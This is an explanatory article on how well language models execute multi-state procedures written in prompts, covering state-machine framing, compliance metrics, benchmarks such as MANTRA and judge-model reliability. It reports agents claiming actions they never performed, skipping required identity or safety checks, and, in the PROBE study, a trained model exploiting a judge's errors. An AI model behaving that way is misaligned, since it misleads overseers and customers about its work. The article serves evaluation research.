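# Do language models follow multi-state procedures written in their prompts?

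## What following a procedure in a prompt means

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt, the text that a developer or user supplies. Prompts for practical work often contain a procedure, or protocol, with a starting stage, rules for moving to another stage when something happens, and steps to carry out along the way. The stages are called states, a move between them is a transition, and the event that must cause the move is a trigger. Customer support is a common setting for protocols. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with about 350,000 real support transcripts and produced 80 written procedures for testing models. Customer support requires a model to keep track of a conversation over many turns, collect missing information, use the right software and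 cope when that software returns an error.

A small invented protocol is enough to show what this involves:

- A conversation starts in state 0, normal service.
- The customer's second complaint moves it to state 1, caution. Entering state 1 requires an identity check.
- One more complaint moves it from state 1 to state 2, handover to a human. Entering state 2 requires a filed ticket before the transfer.
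- Two calm turns in a row move it from state 1 back to state 0 and reset the complaint count.
- State 2 is final.

The moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are escalations, and the move from 1 back to 0 is a de-escalation.

### The protocol as a finite state machine

Computer scientists describe procedures like this one as finite state machines. Such a machine is always in exactly one of a finite number of states, and it changes state in response to inputs. The usual definition has five parts, written (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of states, and Σ is the set of possible inputs. The transition function δ takes the current state and one input and gives the next state. The machine begins in the start state q₀, and F is the set of final states, where the procedure ends. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025), a method for writing prompts as state machines, maps the wording of a prompt onto these five parts.

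For the support protocol, Σ has two members, "complaint" and "calm", provided that every customer message counts as one or the other. The obvious choice for Q is {0, 1, 2}, but it does not work. A complaint in state 0 leaves the conversation where it is if it is the first, and moves it to state 1 if it is the second, whereas δ must give a single answer for each pair of state and input. The same problem arises in state 1 with calm turns. To repair the definition, one has to split the states so that each carries its own count:

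| Current state | After a complaint | After a calm turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0a: normal, no complaint on the count | 0b | 0a |
| 0b: normal, one complaint on the count | 1a, with an identity check | 0b |
| 1a: caution, no calm turn yet | 2, with a ticket and then the transfer | 1b |
| 1b: caution, one calm turn | 2, with a ticket and then the transfer | 0a, count back to zero |
| 2: handover | 2 | 2 |

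Q therefore has five members, q₀ is 0a, and F contains only state 2. The five parts of the definition don't include the required steps. Some versions add an output function, which attaches an action to a pair of state and input, and the steps fit naturally there. For example, the identity check is attached to a complaint in state 0b. A customer who calms down and later complains twice more enters state 1 a second time, so on a literal reading the agent must check that customer's identity again.

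Filling in the table also requires decisions that a writer of prose can skip. In *deterministic finite state machine*, an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's dictionary of algorithms, Black (2005) notes that a machine with at least one transition for every state and symbol is sometimes called "complete". The table is complete only because of two assumptions: every message is either a complaint or calm, and a calm turn in state 0 does not remove the first complaint from the count. The prose version specifies neither, and it also omits what to do when a customer fails the identity check. In these cases the model has to act without an instruction, and it would be hard to call its choice a violation.

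### The complaint count is hidden memory

Suppose six customer messages arrive in this order: complaint, calm, complaint, calm, calm, complaint. The states after each message are 0b, 0b, 1a, 1b, 0a and 0b. After the sixth message, the conversation is in normal service with one complaint counted, so an ordinary answer is correct. A model that only tallied the complaints in the transcript would reach three and hand the customer over to a human. The third and sixth messages could even have identical wording, but only the third calls for an identity check.

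Neither the conversation nor the usual way of running a model records the count. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. (A beta feature lets the server keep the history for a short time instead of having it resent.) The model must therefore reconstruct the count from the text at each turn. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses this arrangement as its experimental baseline and calls it the raw transcript.

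A language model can in principle act as a state machine. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with room for only two tokens (the small units of text that models process) can simulate any finite state machine. One token holds the current state and the other holds the input, and the model appends the next state. The proof establishes what some model could compute, but not how well any trained model does it. It also requires the current state to be in the text, and an ordinary support chat doesn't include it unless the model or the surrounding software writes it down.

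### System prompt, context window, tool call and agent

The protocol is normally in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and applies from the first turn. The complaints are in the customer's messages, so in a long conversation the model has to apply a rule from the start of the text to complaints scattered much later in it.

All of this has to fit in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself, and likens to a "working memory". The system prompt, messages and tool results all take up space in the window, which holds up to a million tokens in the newest Claude models.

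Text can also leave the context window, which can erase a hidden count. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Another technique, compaction, replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary. A summary that records only that the customer was unhappy about a bill would omit whether there had been one complaint or two, which the protocol depends on. A model may also keep a tally in its "thinking", the working text it generates before a reply. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier thinking by default for its recent models but strips it for older ones, so an older model would lose the tally at the next user turn.

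A model calls a tool when it needs to do something other than write to the customer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In the support protocol, the identity check might be a call to a customer database. The model can tell the customer that the check is complete whether or not it made that call. The trace, the ordered record of what the model said and which tools it called, shows whether the call was made.

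OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a model with tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes agents, which control their own decisions as they go, from workflows, in which predefined code directs the model. The support protocol could be implemented as either. A workflow would store the state in a variable and might use the model only to decide whether a message is a complaint. An agent receives the protocol as text and has to classify the message, update the state, choose the tools and write the reply itself.

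### Protocols and fixed constraints

The instruction "Always answer in French" applies throughout a conversation, but it is a fixed constraint rather than a protocol because applying it correctly does not depend on what happened earlier. A reviewer can check any reply without reading the others, and a state machine for the instruction would need only one state.

A conditional rule can still be of this simple type. In an example from *SIT-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing conversational agents, the agent must offer a supervisor if the customer asks for a refund above a set amount or mentions legal action. In the test message, the customer demands $500 and threatens to call a lawyer, so that message alone determines what the agent should do. *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns the translation of written policies into checkable programs, has an escalation rule that depends on earlier turns as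 well. The agent must transfer the user to a human once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasings and renewed dissatisfaction count, but a turn that adds new information or asks a distinct new question does not. Judging the agent's last reply therefore requires reading the whole conversation and classifying every user turn. The support protocol has this difficulty too, and it also has rules for returning to a lower level.

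Real prompts usually mix constraints that apply throughout with steps that depend on the current state. Jin's scheme lists the constraints separately from the states and triggers. In his example, a maths tutor for kindergarten children, one constraint is never to reveal an answer except when correcting a wrong one. Even this constraint requires checking the child's last reply, so the distinction is one of degree and depends on how much of the earlier conversation a rule makes relevant. Rules about language or format make little of it relevant, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can follow a protocol.

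### Execution is separate from stated reasoning

Researchers use "faithful" for two properties. Faithful execution, or procedural compliance, means that the trace agrees with the protocol. Faithful reasoning means that the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that produced its answer. A model can have either property without the other. It might check the customer's identity at the right moment but give an explanation unrelated to why it did so. It might also write, accurately, that it has lost count, and then escalate wrongly. Judging compliance requires only the protocol and the trace, not a theory of what happened inside the model.

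### Where execution can fail

The first error a model can make is to misread the rule. For example, it might take "two calm turns in a row" to mean two calm turns in total, or "second complaint" to mean two complaints in a row. It would then follow the wrong procedure consistently.

A model that has understood the rule must then keep track of the state, including the hidden count, and detect the trigger. A fixed word is much easier to detect than a kind of behaviour. A sarcastic "great, thanks" may or may not be a complaint, and a customer who repeats a question may be complaining or only asking again. But detection can fail even with a fixed word. One model in Jin's tutoring experiment rejected "more" because the prompt had "MORE".

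The model then has to do the step. Zhang and colleagues sort the errors an agent can make here into six types, for projects where a user asks for steps one at a time. It can repeat a finished step without permission, carry out a cancelled one, start a step before its prerequisites are met, omit a step that is due, perform a step nobody asked for, or refuse to redo a step when the user has authorised it. An agent can make these errors even when it knows the state. In one episode, the model had an accurate checklist, wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist", and repeated it anyway.

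Finally, a model can follow or break a procedure in how it reports its actions. If it skips the identity check, it can tell the customer that it made the check, or it can say nothing about it, which is a silent skip. Laskar and colleagues fail any conversation in which the agent claims an action it did not perform. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also compares an agent's claims of having acted with its tool calls, and it checks the agent's actions and its statements about the policy separately.

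These failures can produce the same behaviour. If an agent stays in normal service after a second complaint, when it should have changed state, it may have failed to recognise the complaint, lost track of the first one, or misread the rule. The trace shows that the transition is missing but often not why, so an experiment has to separate the causes, for example by giving the model the correct state and checking whether the error goes away.

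### Why the path matters as well as the result

Cao and colleagues argue that when scoring is based only on the outcome, an agent that bypassed authorisation gets the same score as one that followed every required step. Even if the customer is satisfied either way, the difference matters to a company that must later show an auditor that it checked a caller's identity before discussing an account.

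In safety-critical work, being correct includes following the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the example of a clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. They count the agent as incorrect even if its recommendation is right, because the check is there to protect patients whom the usual recommendation would harm. The order of steps can matter too. If the support agent files its ticket just after the transfer, the final records may look normal, even though a human colleague took over the conversation without the ticket. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore adds checks on the trace to the final-state test in a telecom support benchmark, including whether the agent identified the customer, obtained consent and diagnosed the fault before intervening.

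Following a procedure also makes similar cases take similar routes, which makes it easier for an organisation to plan staffing, set permissions and investigate complaints. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes this as trading some of the model's autonomy for a more predictable process. The loss of autonomy matters because a written procedure rarely covers every acceptable route. Cao and colleagues found tasks in an existing benchmark whose definitions left out legitimate ways of proceeding. How much a departure matters depends on the step's purpose, so skipping an identity check, which protects the account holder, is more serious than changing the order of two database lookups, which may affect nobody.

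## Scoring a transcript against the procedure

To score a conversation, an evaluator compares the state the protocol required after each turn with the state the model was in. The table does this for a conversation of eight customer messages under the support protocol. Model A escalates correctly but never de-escalates. Model B never hands over to a human.

| Turn | Customer message | Required state | Model A | Model B |
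|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | calm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | calm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | complaint | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | complaint | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | complaint | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | calm | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the formulas below, T is the number of turns, sₜ is the required state after turn t, mₜ is the model's state, and xₜ is the customer's message. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

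### Measures based on the state

State accuracy is the share of turns on which the model is in the required state:

(1/T) Σₜ 1[mₜ = sₜ]

Model A scores 5/8. It gets credit for turns 7 and 8, although it is in state 2 only because of its earlier mistake. State 2 is final, so the score also rises with the length of the conversation. With twelve more messages after turn 8, Model A would score 17/20 without having done anything better.

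A stricter measure is the share of turns completed before the first violation. If f is the first turn on which mₜ and sₜ differ, the score is (f − 1)/T, or 1 if they never differ. Model A gets 3/8, as would a model that made the same mistake on turn 4 but recovered on turn 5. The score also depends on where the difficult turn comes, which in this conversation is turn 4, the first that requires a de-escalation. Jin uses a measure of this kind for the 21-turn kindergarten tutor and ends each run at the first violation. Ten of the 21 turns belong to a scripted student and always count as correct, so a score of 10/21 means that the tutor got five of its own 11 turns right.

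Transition accuracy asks whether each move was correct given the state the model was already in:

(1/T) Σₜ 1[mₜ = δ(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)], with m₀ = q₀

Model A scores 7/8. Its only wrong transition is on turn 4. On turn 5 it is in state 1 and receives a complaint, so it is right to hand over, and it then correctly stays in state 2. (Strictly, δ needs the split states that carry the counts, but a complaint leads to state 2 from both 1a and 1b, so the count doesn't matter here.) This measure is good for diagnosis because it counts each error only once. However, it doesn't measure how much damage the error did, and it can hide a complete inability to make one type of transition. Model A had one occasion to de-escalate and failed, which a separate score for each type of transition would show as 0 out of 1.

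| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| State accuracy | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| Turns before the first violation | 3/8 | 6/8 |
| Transition accuracy from own previous state | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Final state correct | 1 | 0 |

Model A gets a perfect score for its final state, but it hands the customer over to a human on turn 5 instead of turn 7. Model B scores at least as well on the other three measures, but it leaves a customer who has complained five times without a human. Which model is better depends on whether the company worries more about wasting its staff's time or abandoning customers, which the four scores don't measure.

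### Steps, order and forbidden actions

Coverage is the share of required steps that the model carried out, or |R ∩ D| / |R|, where R is the set of required steps and D is the set of steps done. The eight-turn conversation requires an identity check on turn 2, another on turn 6, and a ticket and a transfer on turn 7. Suppose Model A does whatever its own state calls for, so it checks identity on turn 2 and files the ticket and transfers the customer on turn 5. Its coverage is 3/3 if the evaluator counts each kind of step once, 3/4 if they count every occurrence, and 1/4 if they also require each step to happen on the right turn. An evaluator who wants a pass or fail must also choose a threshold.

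An order constraint such as "file the ticket before the transfer" holds if every transfer in the trace has a ticket somewhere before it. Model A satisfies this constraint, and so does Model B, because it never transfers anyone. Model A breaks a forbidden-action rule such as "no transfer while the required state is 0 or 1" on turn 5, but a model that called no tools would never break it. Scoring therefore needs to pair prohibitions with required steps.

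Elkoussy and Perez combine such constraints into one compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

The evaluator chooses how much weight each type of constraint gets. Elkoussy and Perez sort their constraints into six layers: branching, arguments copied from the prompt, the overall sequence of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments, including computed values. They put about 73% of the weight on sequence, pair order and counts. Exact arguments get little weight because one early arithmetic error fails every check that depends on it.

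They tested seven models on synthetic workflows and found that a model could follow the procedure and still answer wrongly, or break it and still answer correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 on compliance and gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 and was right in 43.3%. The scores for individual layers are more informative than the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls but only 15.3% of the checks on overall sequence, so it usually made the right number of calls in the wrong order.

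### Alignments from process mining

Businesses had a version of this problem long before language models. Process mining studies business processes through their event logs. One branch, conformance checking, compares a recorded trace with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) names rules, token-based replay and alignments as the three main groups of techniques. Elkoussy and Perez's constraints derive from the rule-based group.

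Token-based replay represents the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the steps that are currently possible. Each step consumes some tokens and produces others. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) calculates its fitness score from the number of tokens consumed, produced, missing when a step occurred, and remaining at the end. Replay inserts missing tokens so that it can continue, and after several violations the surplus can make later violations look legitimate, a known weakness called token flooding. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) points out that replay also does not produce a path through the process that would explain the trace.

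An alignment produces a score by comparing the trace with a compliant path and finding the pairing with the lowest cost. Under the default costs in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020), a matching event costs 0, and an event that appears only in the trace or only in the path costs 1. Fitness is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest cost to the worst-case cost.

The default costs give a strange result for Model A. Its trace has 11 events, eight customer messages and three agent actions. The lowest-cost way to make it compliant is to delete one of the calm messages, at a cost of 1, because Model A would then have been right to hand over on turn 5. The worst case costs 17, which is the 11 events in the trace plus the six in the shortest complete path through the protocol. Fitness is therefore 16/17, or 0.94, and the alignment in effect counts the customer's message as the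 error instead of Model A's handover.

The evaluator can prevent this by not allowing changes to the customer's messages. Then only the first identity check matches. The early ticket and transfer add a penalty of 2, and the missing identity check, ticket and transfer on turns 6 and 7 add 3. The worst-case penalty is now 7, so fitness falls to 2/7, or 0.29. Alignments suit procedures with many acceptable routes because the method searches for the nearest one, but in a dialogue the penalties have to reflect which events the agent controls.

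### MANTRA: from a manual to checks

All these measures require someone to turn the written procedure into something a program can check, which is slow for a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. Its pipeline takes a manual and a list of tools, splits the manual into sections, links the sections that refer to each other, and samples a few of them. GPT-5.4 then uses the sample to write a scenario, which consists of a request to the agent and the relevant facts in the database. In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor, and the monitor is in stock.

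GPT-5.4 next writes checks for the scenario. A "call" check requires a call to a particular tool with particular arguments, and a "no-call" check forbids one. "Before" and "after" checks restrict the order of two calls, but they apply only if the restricted call occurs. "Precedes" and "follows" checks also require both calls to be in the trace. In the support protocol, Model B makes neither call, so it would pass "transfer after ticket" but fail "ticket precedes transfer".

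The checks may be wrong, so GPT-5.4 also independently describes the same sections as a "world model", a state-transition system that lists, for each tool, what must be true before a call and what becomes true after it. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, then searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model conflict.

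In the forward direction, Z3 searches for a trace that passes every check but violates a precondition in the world model. For the monitor, it found a trace that assigned a warehouse picker before checking the inventory. The checks required both calls but did not specify their order, so the repair added "check inventory precedes assign picker". In the backward direction, Z3 searches for a trace that the world model allows but that fails exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict. A language model selects what to repair, and the search repeats for up to five rounds. The pipeline can pass unresolved cases to a human reviewer, but the team discarded them for this benchmark.

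Of 703 generated test cases, 285 were kept. They cover six domains: company purchasing and travel, airline cabin safety, the doctor's job in a video game, and the retail, airline and telecom settings of an existing benchmark. The cabin-safety manual is the longest, with 16,644 words and 148 tools.

The same model wrote both the checks and the world model from the manual, so the two can agree even if both contain the same misreading. Anand and colleagues inspected all the automatically validated cases and found no shared misreadings, though they removed or corrected some cases for other reasons.

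### MANTRA's results and the case for repeated attempts

Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task. All six were small or low-cost, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems. None of the six reached very high compliance, and Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, did best overall.

Because there were five attempts, the results can show consistency as well as average success. If a model succeeds αᵢ times in n attempts at task i, and there are N tasks, then

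pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(αᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. When n and k are both 5, it is simply the share of tasks that the model got right every time. The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. These are the results of five of the models on the 31 telecom tasks:

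| Model | Average attempt | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma4 8B | 53.5% | 67.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 58.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20.9B | 48.4% | 61.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 8.2B | 40.0% | 51.6% | 29.0% |

Gemma4 has a better average than Claude Haiku 4.5 but succeeds on every attempt at fewer tasks. The ranking is uncertain because, with so few tasks, the confidence intervals extend roughly 16 to 18 points either way. The pattern within each row is clearer. If GPT-5.4-mini had an independent 56.8% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all five attempts at only about 6% of tasks. It actually succeeded on all five attempts at 45% of tasks, on some at 26%, and on none at 29%. Most of its failures are therefore tied to particular tasks, and running the agent again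 would not fix them. A pass^k score doesn't show which rule the agent broke, or whether it broke the same one each time.

For that, Anand and colleagues sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The call that an order check refers to never happened | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The calls happened in the wrong order | 2% |
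| Every option in an either/or check failed | 1% |

The missing calls were mostly lookups, such as checking inventory or reading the details of an order. In the retail, airline and telecom domains, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human when the agent should have handled the request under the policy. The shares are calculated from checks rather than mistakes, and one skipped lookup can fail several checks.

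Elkoussy and Perez found that overall sequence was the weakest layer for every model, which seems to conflict with MANTRA's 2% for wrong order. The difference probably comes from the checks. Elkoussy and Perez derive their constraints from a complete reference trace, including its whole sequence, so a model that batches several calls together can violate many of them. MANTRA averages about three to six checks per task, and its order checks cover particular dependencies. It also classifies a failed order check as a missing call if the earlier step never happened. A claim that models are good or bad at ordering steps is therefore hard to interpret without the list of constraints used to test it.

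Anand and colleagues also measured premature writes, which are attempts in which the agent called a tool that changes something before calling any tool that looks something up. Among the five models they give figures for, the rate in cabin safety ranged from 35.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.3% for Gemma4. Qwen3.6 never wrote first in the airline and retail domains, and they suggest that this explains its lead there. The retail figures don't support this very well, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma4 also had a rate of 0% and did much worse.

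The number of lookups separates the models better. In successful retail attempts, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 lookups, and every other model averaged between 1.84 and 2.56. In one retail task, the customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups and correctly changed nothing. Gemma4 and the smaller Qwen3 each looked up the order once and then tried to modify it. Neither attempt counts as a premature write, since a lookup came first, but both broke the procedure.

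### Rules, judge models and human annotators

A rule-based check gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it finds only the faults that someone has written a rule for. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's trace, can read free text and apply rules that nobody has formalised. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two on a simulated support desk. It took correct runs from a scripted agent and inserted one fault at a time, which gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones with known labels.

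A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, including skipped eligibility checks and refunds of the wrong amount. It missed every fault of the other two types because no rule covered them. In these, the agent either fetched the order again instead of reading the refund policy or added an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi then had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the same runs using only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, as expected given that the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean counterparts flagged, which was zero here. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs,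 including 99% of the faulty ones, and could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

The larger judge did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 had the same wording. When a model operated the support desk, 13 of 60 runs stopped too early or ended in the wrong outcome, and the judge flagged only 6 of these natural mistakes. Both judges are small, older models, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. However, no judge can detect a missing check from the reply alone if skipping the check doesn't change the reply.

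Comparisons with people usually report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share pₒ of cases and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). The correction can be large. In a side experiment, Elkoussy and Perez had a rule and a judge model decide whether an agent's answer was based on its tool results, and the two agreed on 77.6% of traces. Because both rejected most answers (the rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%), chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and κ was only 0.09.

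*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap on four rules for a flight-booking agent that require some interpretation, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two human annotators, both also authors, labelled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.985). The judge model matched their consensus on 39.6% of the cases. The team had used the judge's verdicts to train a second model to provoke violations, and that model learned to exploit the judge's errors. In one training run, the number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, and a deterministic check confirmed none of them.

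Other validations are more favourable. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used rubrics written for each task to score 50 turns on four aspects of the process, and its scores agreed closely with the average of three experts (κ = 0.851). Cao and colleagues checked 150 judge verdicts by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) suggests why the results vary. On 200 labelled cases from coding agents, judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. Judging compliance with a multi-state protocol requires the same tracking unless someone splits the task into narrower questions.

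*SCOPE* turns a policy into small questions for a cheap model and leaves the counting and logic to ordinary code. On its rule about escalating after three repeats of a request, GPT-5.4-nano judged 56% of dialogues correctly when it applied the whole policy at once and 82% when it answered the small questions. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, reached 89% with extended reasoning and without splitting up the policy. Much of the benefit of splitting it is therefore that cheap models become usable as judges.

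Decomposition also made verdicts more stable. On a different task, identifying which items on a screen a user meant, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of the samples, compared with 5–7% for two open-weight models running SCOPE's programs. Stability is especially important for pass^k, because a single wrong verdict in k attempts can make a reliable agent look unreliable.

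Human annotation remains the reference for all these methods, but it is slow. Jin scored 240 tutoring runs by hand and describes this as an obstacle to larger studies.

### Several valid paths, unstated rules and invisible states

A check can be too strict even when it describes a correct way to do the task. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent fetched the wrong document, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. When a real model operated the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Some of these may be genuine violations, since the original checker had no rule about the full sequence, but a fixed-order rule flags harmless rearrangements as well as skipped lookups. Anand and colleagues found a check in the video-game domain that accepted only cookies as a sugary food for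 a diabetic patient, although another section of the manual listed several alternatives. They corrected it by hand. It is safer for a check to constrain only the order and arguments that the procedure specifies.

Some rules are hard to express as checks on tool calls. Under the cabin-safety manual, for example, passengers should not hear about a bomb threat. Banning every announcement would be too broad, and banning one exact sentence would be useless, so a person or a model has to read the agent's announcements. Sometimes the procedure doesn't specify what to do, such as when a support-desk customer fails the identity check. It is fairer to leave those turns out of the score or add the missing rule to the prompt before the test.

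The transcript may also not show which state the model is in. State accuracy assumes that the evaluator knows mₜ, but in the support protocol, only entering state 1 or 2 triggers a visible action. Model A fails to return to normal service on turn 4, but its reply to a calm customer may look exactly like a correct one. The error becomes visible on turn 5, when the model files a ticket and transfers the customer. An evaluator who looks only at tool calls would therefore count four correct turns before the first violation, when there were actually three.

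Evaluators can ask the model to print its state in every reply, but this makes the task easier because the model can refer back to those printed states on later turns. Alternatively, they can copy the conversation after turn 4, send one more complaint in the copy, and see whether the model transfers the customer. This leaves the original conversation unchanged but requires an extra run for every turn they test.

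## Keeping track of the current state

At every turn of a protocol, a model has to retrieve the last state, apply the rule to the new input, and carry the result forward. In the support protocol, for example, it has to retrieve state 0b, determine that a complaint leads from there to 1a, and keep 1a for the next message. The state of a support chat is often invisible, so researchers usually study these operations on artificial tasks, where the state is a number or a label and every step has one correct result.

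### A running sum with nothing to decide

Much of this work starts from an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025). The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn the user gives a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. Because the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs and the user's words supply the plan, any mistake is a mistake in execution.

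Sinha and colleagues tested the Qwen3 and Gemma3 model families without letting them write out intermediate steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the operations separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look up each number. They conclude that the main difficulty is managing the state, particularly while doing something else.

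### The horizon formula

A simple calculation connects accuracy on one step with the length of task a model can finish. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that p never changes, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects one. The chance of completing H steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s, set

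p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the horizon H is 69 steps if p = 0.99 and 693 steps if p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so a model with a tenth of the error rate has a horizon about ten times as long. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish a model with p = 0.99 from one with p = 0.999.

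The formula overestimates Qwen3-32B's chance of avoiding errors. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, the model would have had a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without an error, but its actual chance was already below 50% by turn 15. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same on every turn, but the model's accuracy fell as the run went on.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, put a whole procedure into one prompt. Each problem gives two numbers, x and y, and a list of steps such as "S3 = S1 + S2", and the model must return the last value. The 55,000 problems have between 5 and 95 steps each. Panda and colleagues also vary the "look-back" from 1, where each step uses the result of the step before it, to 7, where a step may use any of the previous seven results and the model has to keep more of them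 available.

On average across 15 models, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step procedures. Increasing the look-back from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy by 23.85 percentage points. (The first version of the paper, with 14 models, gave 61%, 20% and 18.43 points.) Overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b. All the models are open, and none of the leading commercial models were tested.

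Many of the failures had causes other than arithmetic errors. Some outputs had no answer in the required format because the model repeated the prompt, wrote something irrelevant or never finished. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 24.63 percentage points as the procedures got longer, so missing answers could explain at most about 25 points of the 43-point drop in accuracy.

Other models answered too early. On a five-step problem whose answer is 8, Mistral-7B-Instruct first answered 12. It then worked through the steps correctly and arrived at 8, but still gave 12 as its final result. For the same problem, Panda and colleagues show Olmo-3-7B-Think answering 42, the number in the prompt's sample answer, and also show a step-by-step solution by that model that correctly reaches 8. The main score counts only the first answer, so a model that copies the sample answer and then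 solves the problem correctly still fails.

The third kind of failure is the under-executed trace, which contains fewer steps than the procedure. In the first version of the paper, the share of such traces rose from 24.25% for the shortest procedures to 50.87% for the longest, while the share with exactly the right number of steps fell from 70.88% to 46.84%. Panda and colleagues interpret this as models losing track of the procedure before the end. But the prompt for that version included an instruction to work internally and output only the result, so models that produced short traces may just have been following it. The current prompt has contradictory instructions, since it requires every intermediate step but also says that "the output must contain only the tagged answer".

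The arithmetic also makes the final answer weak evidence of whether a model followed the procedure. Multiplication-only procedures produce numbers of up to 191 digits, and the answer must match to three decimal places, so a model can follow the procedure and still get the answer wrong. In addition-only procedures with a look-back of 1, every step adds y, so a model can calculate the answer after 95 steps as x + 95y without following the procedure. Even in the five-step problem above, one step's result is never used later, so a model could get that step wrong and still answer correctly.

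### One error rate does not fit both averages

A constant error rate doesn't explain Panda and colleagues' averages, because the two ends of the range imply different values of the per-step accuracy p. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps implies p = 0.63^(1/5), or about 0.912, while 20% after 95 steps implies p = 0.20^(1/95), or about 0.983. The table compares the two rates with two other explanations.

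| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 63% | 20% |
| Every model has p = 0.912 | 63% | 0.02% |
| Every model has p = 0.983 | 92% | 20% |
| Half the models have p = 0.80 and half have p = 0.99 | 64% | 19% |
| Every model has p = 0.987 but also fails 33% of problems of any length | 63% | 19% |

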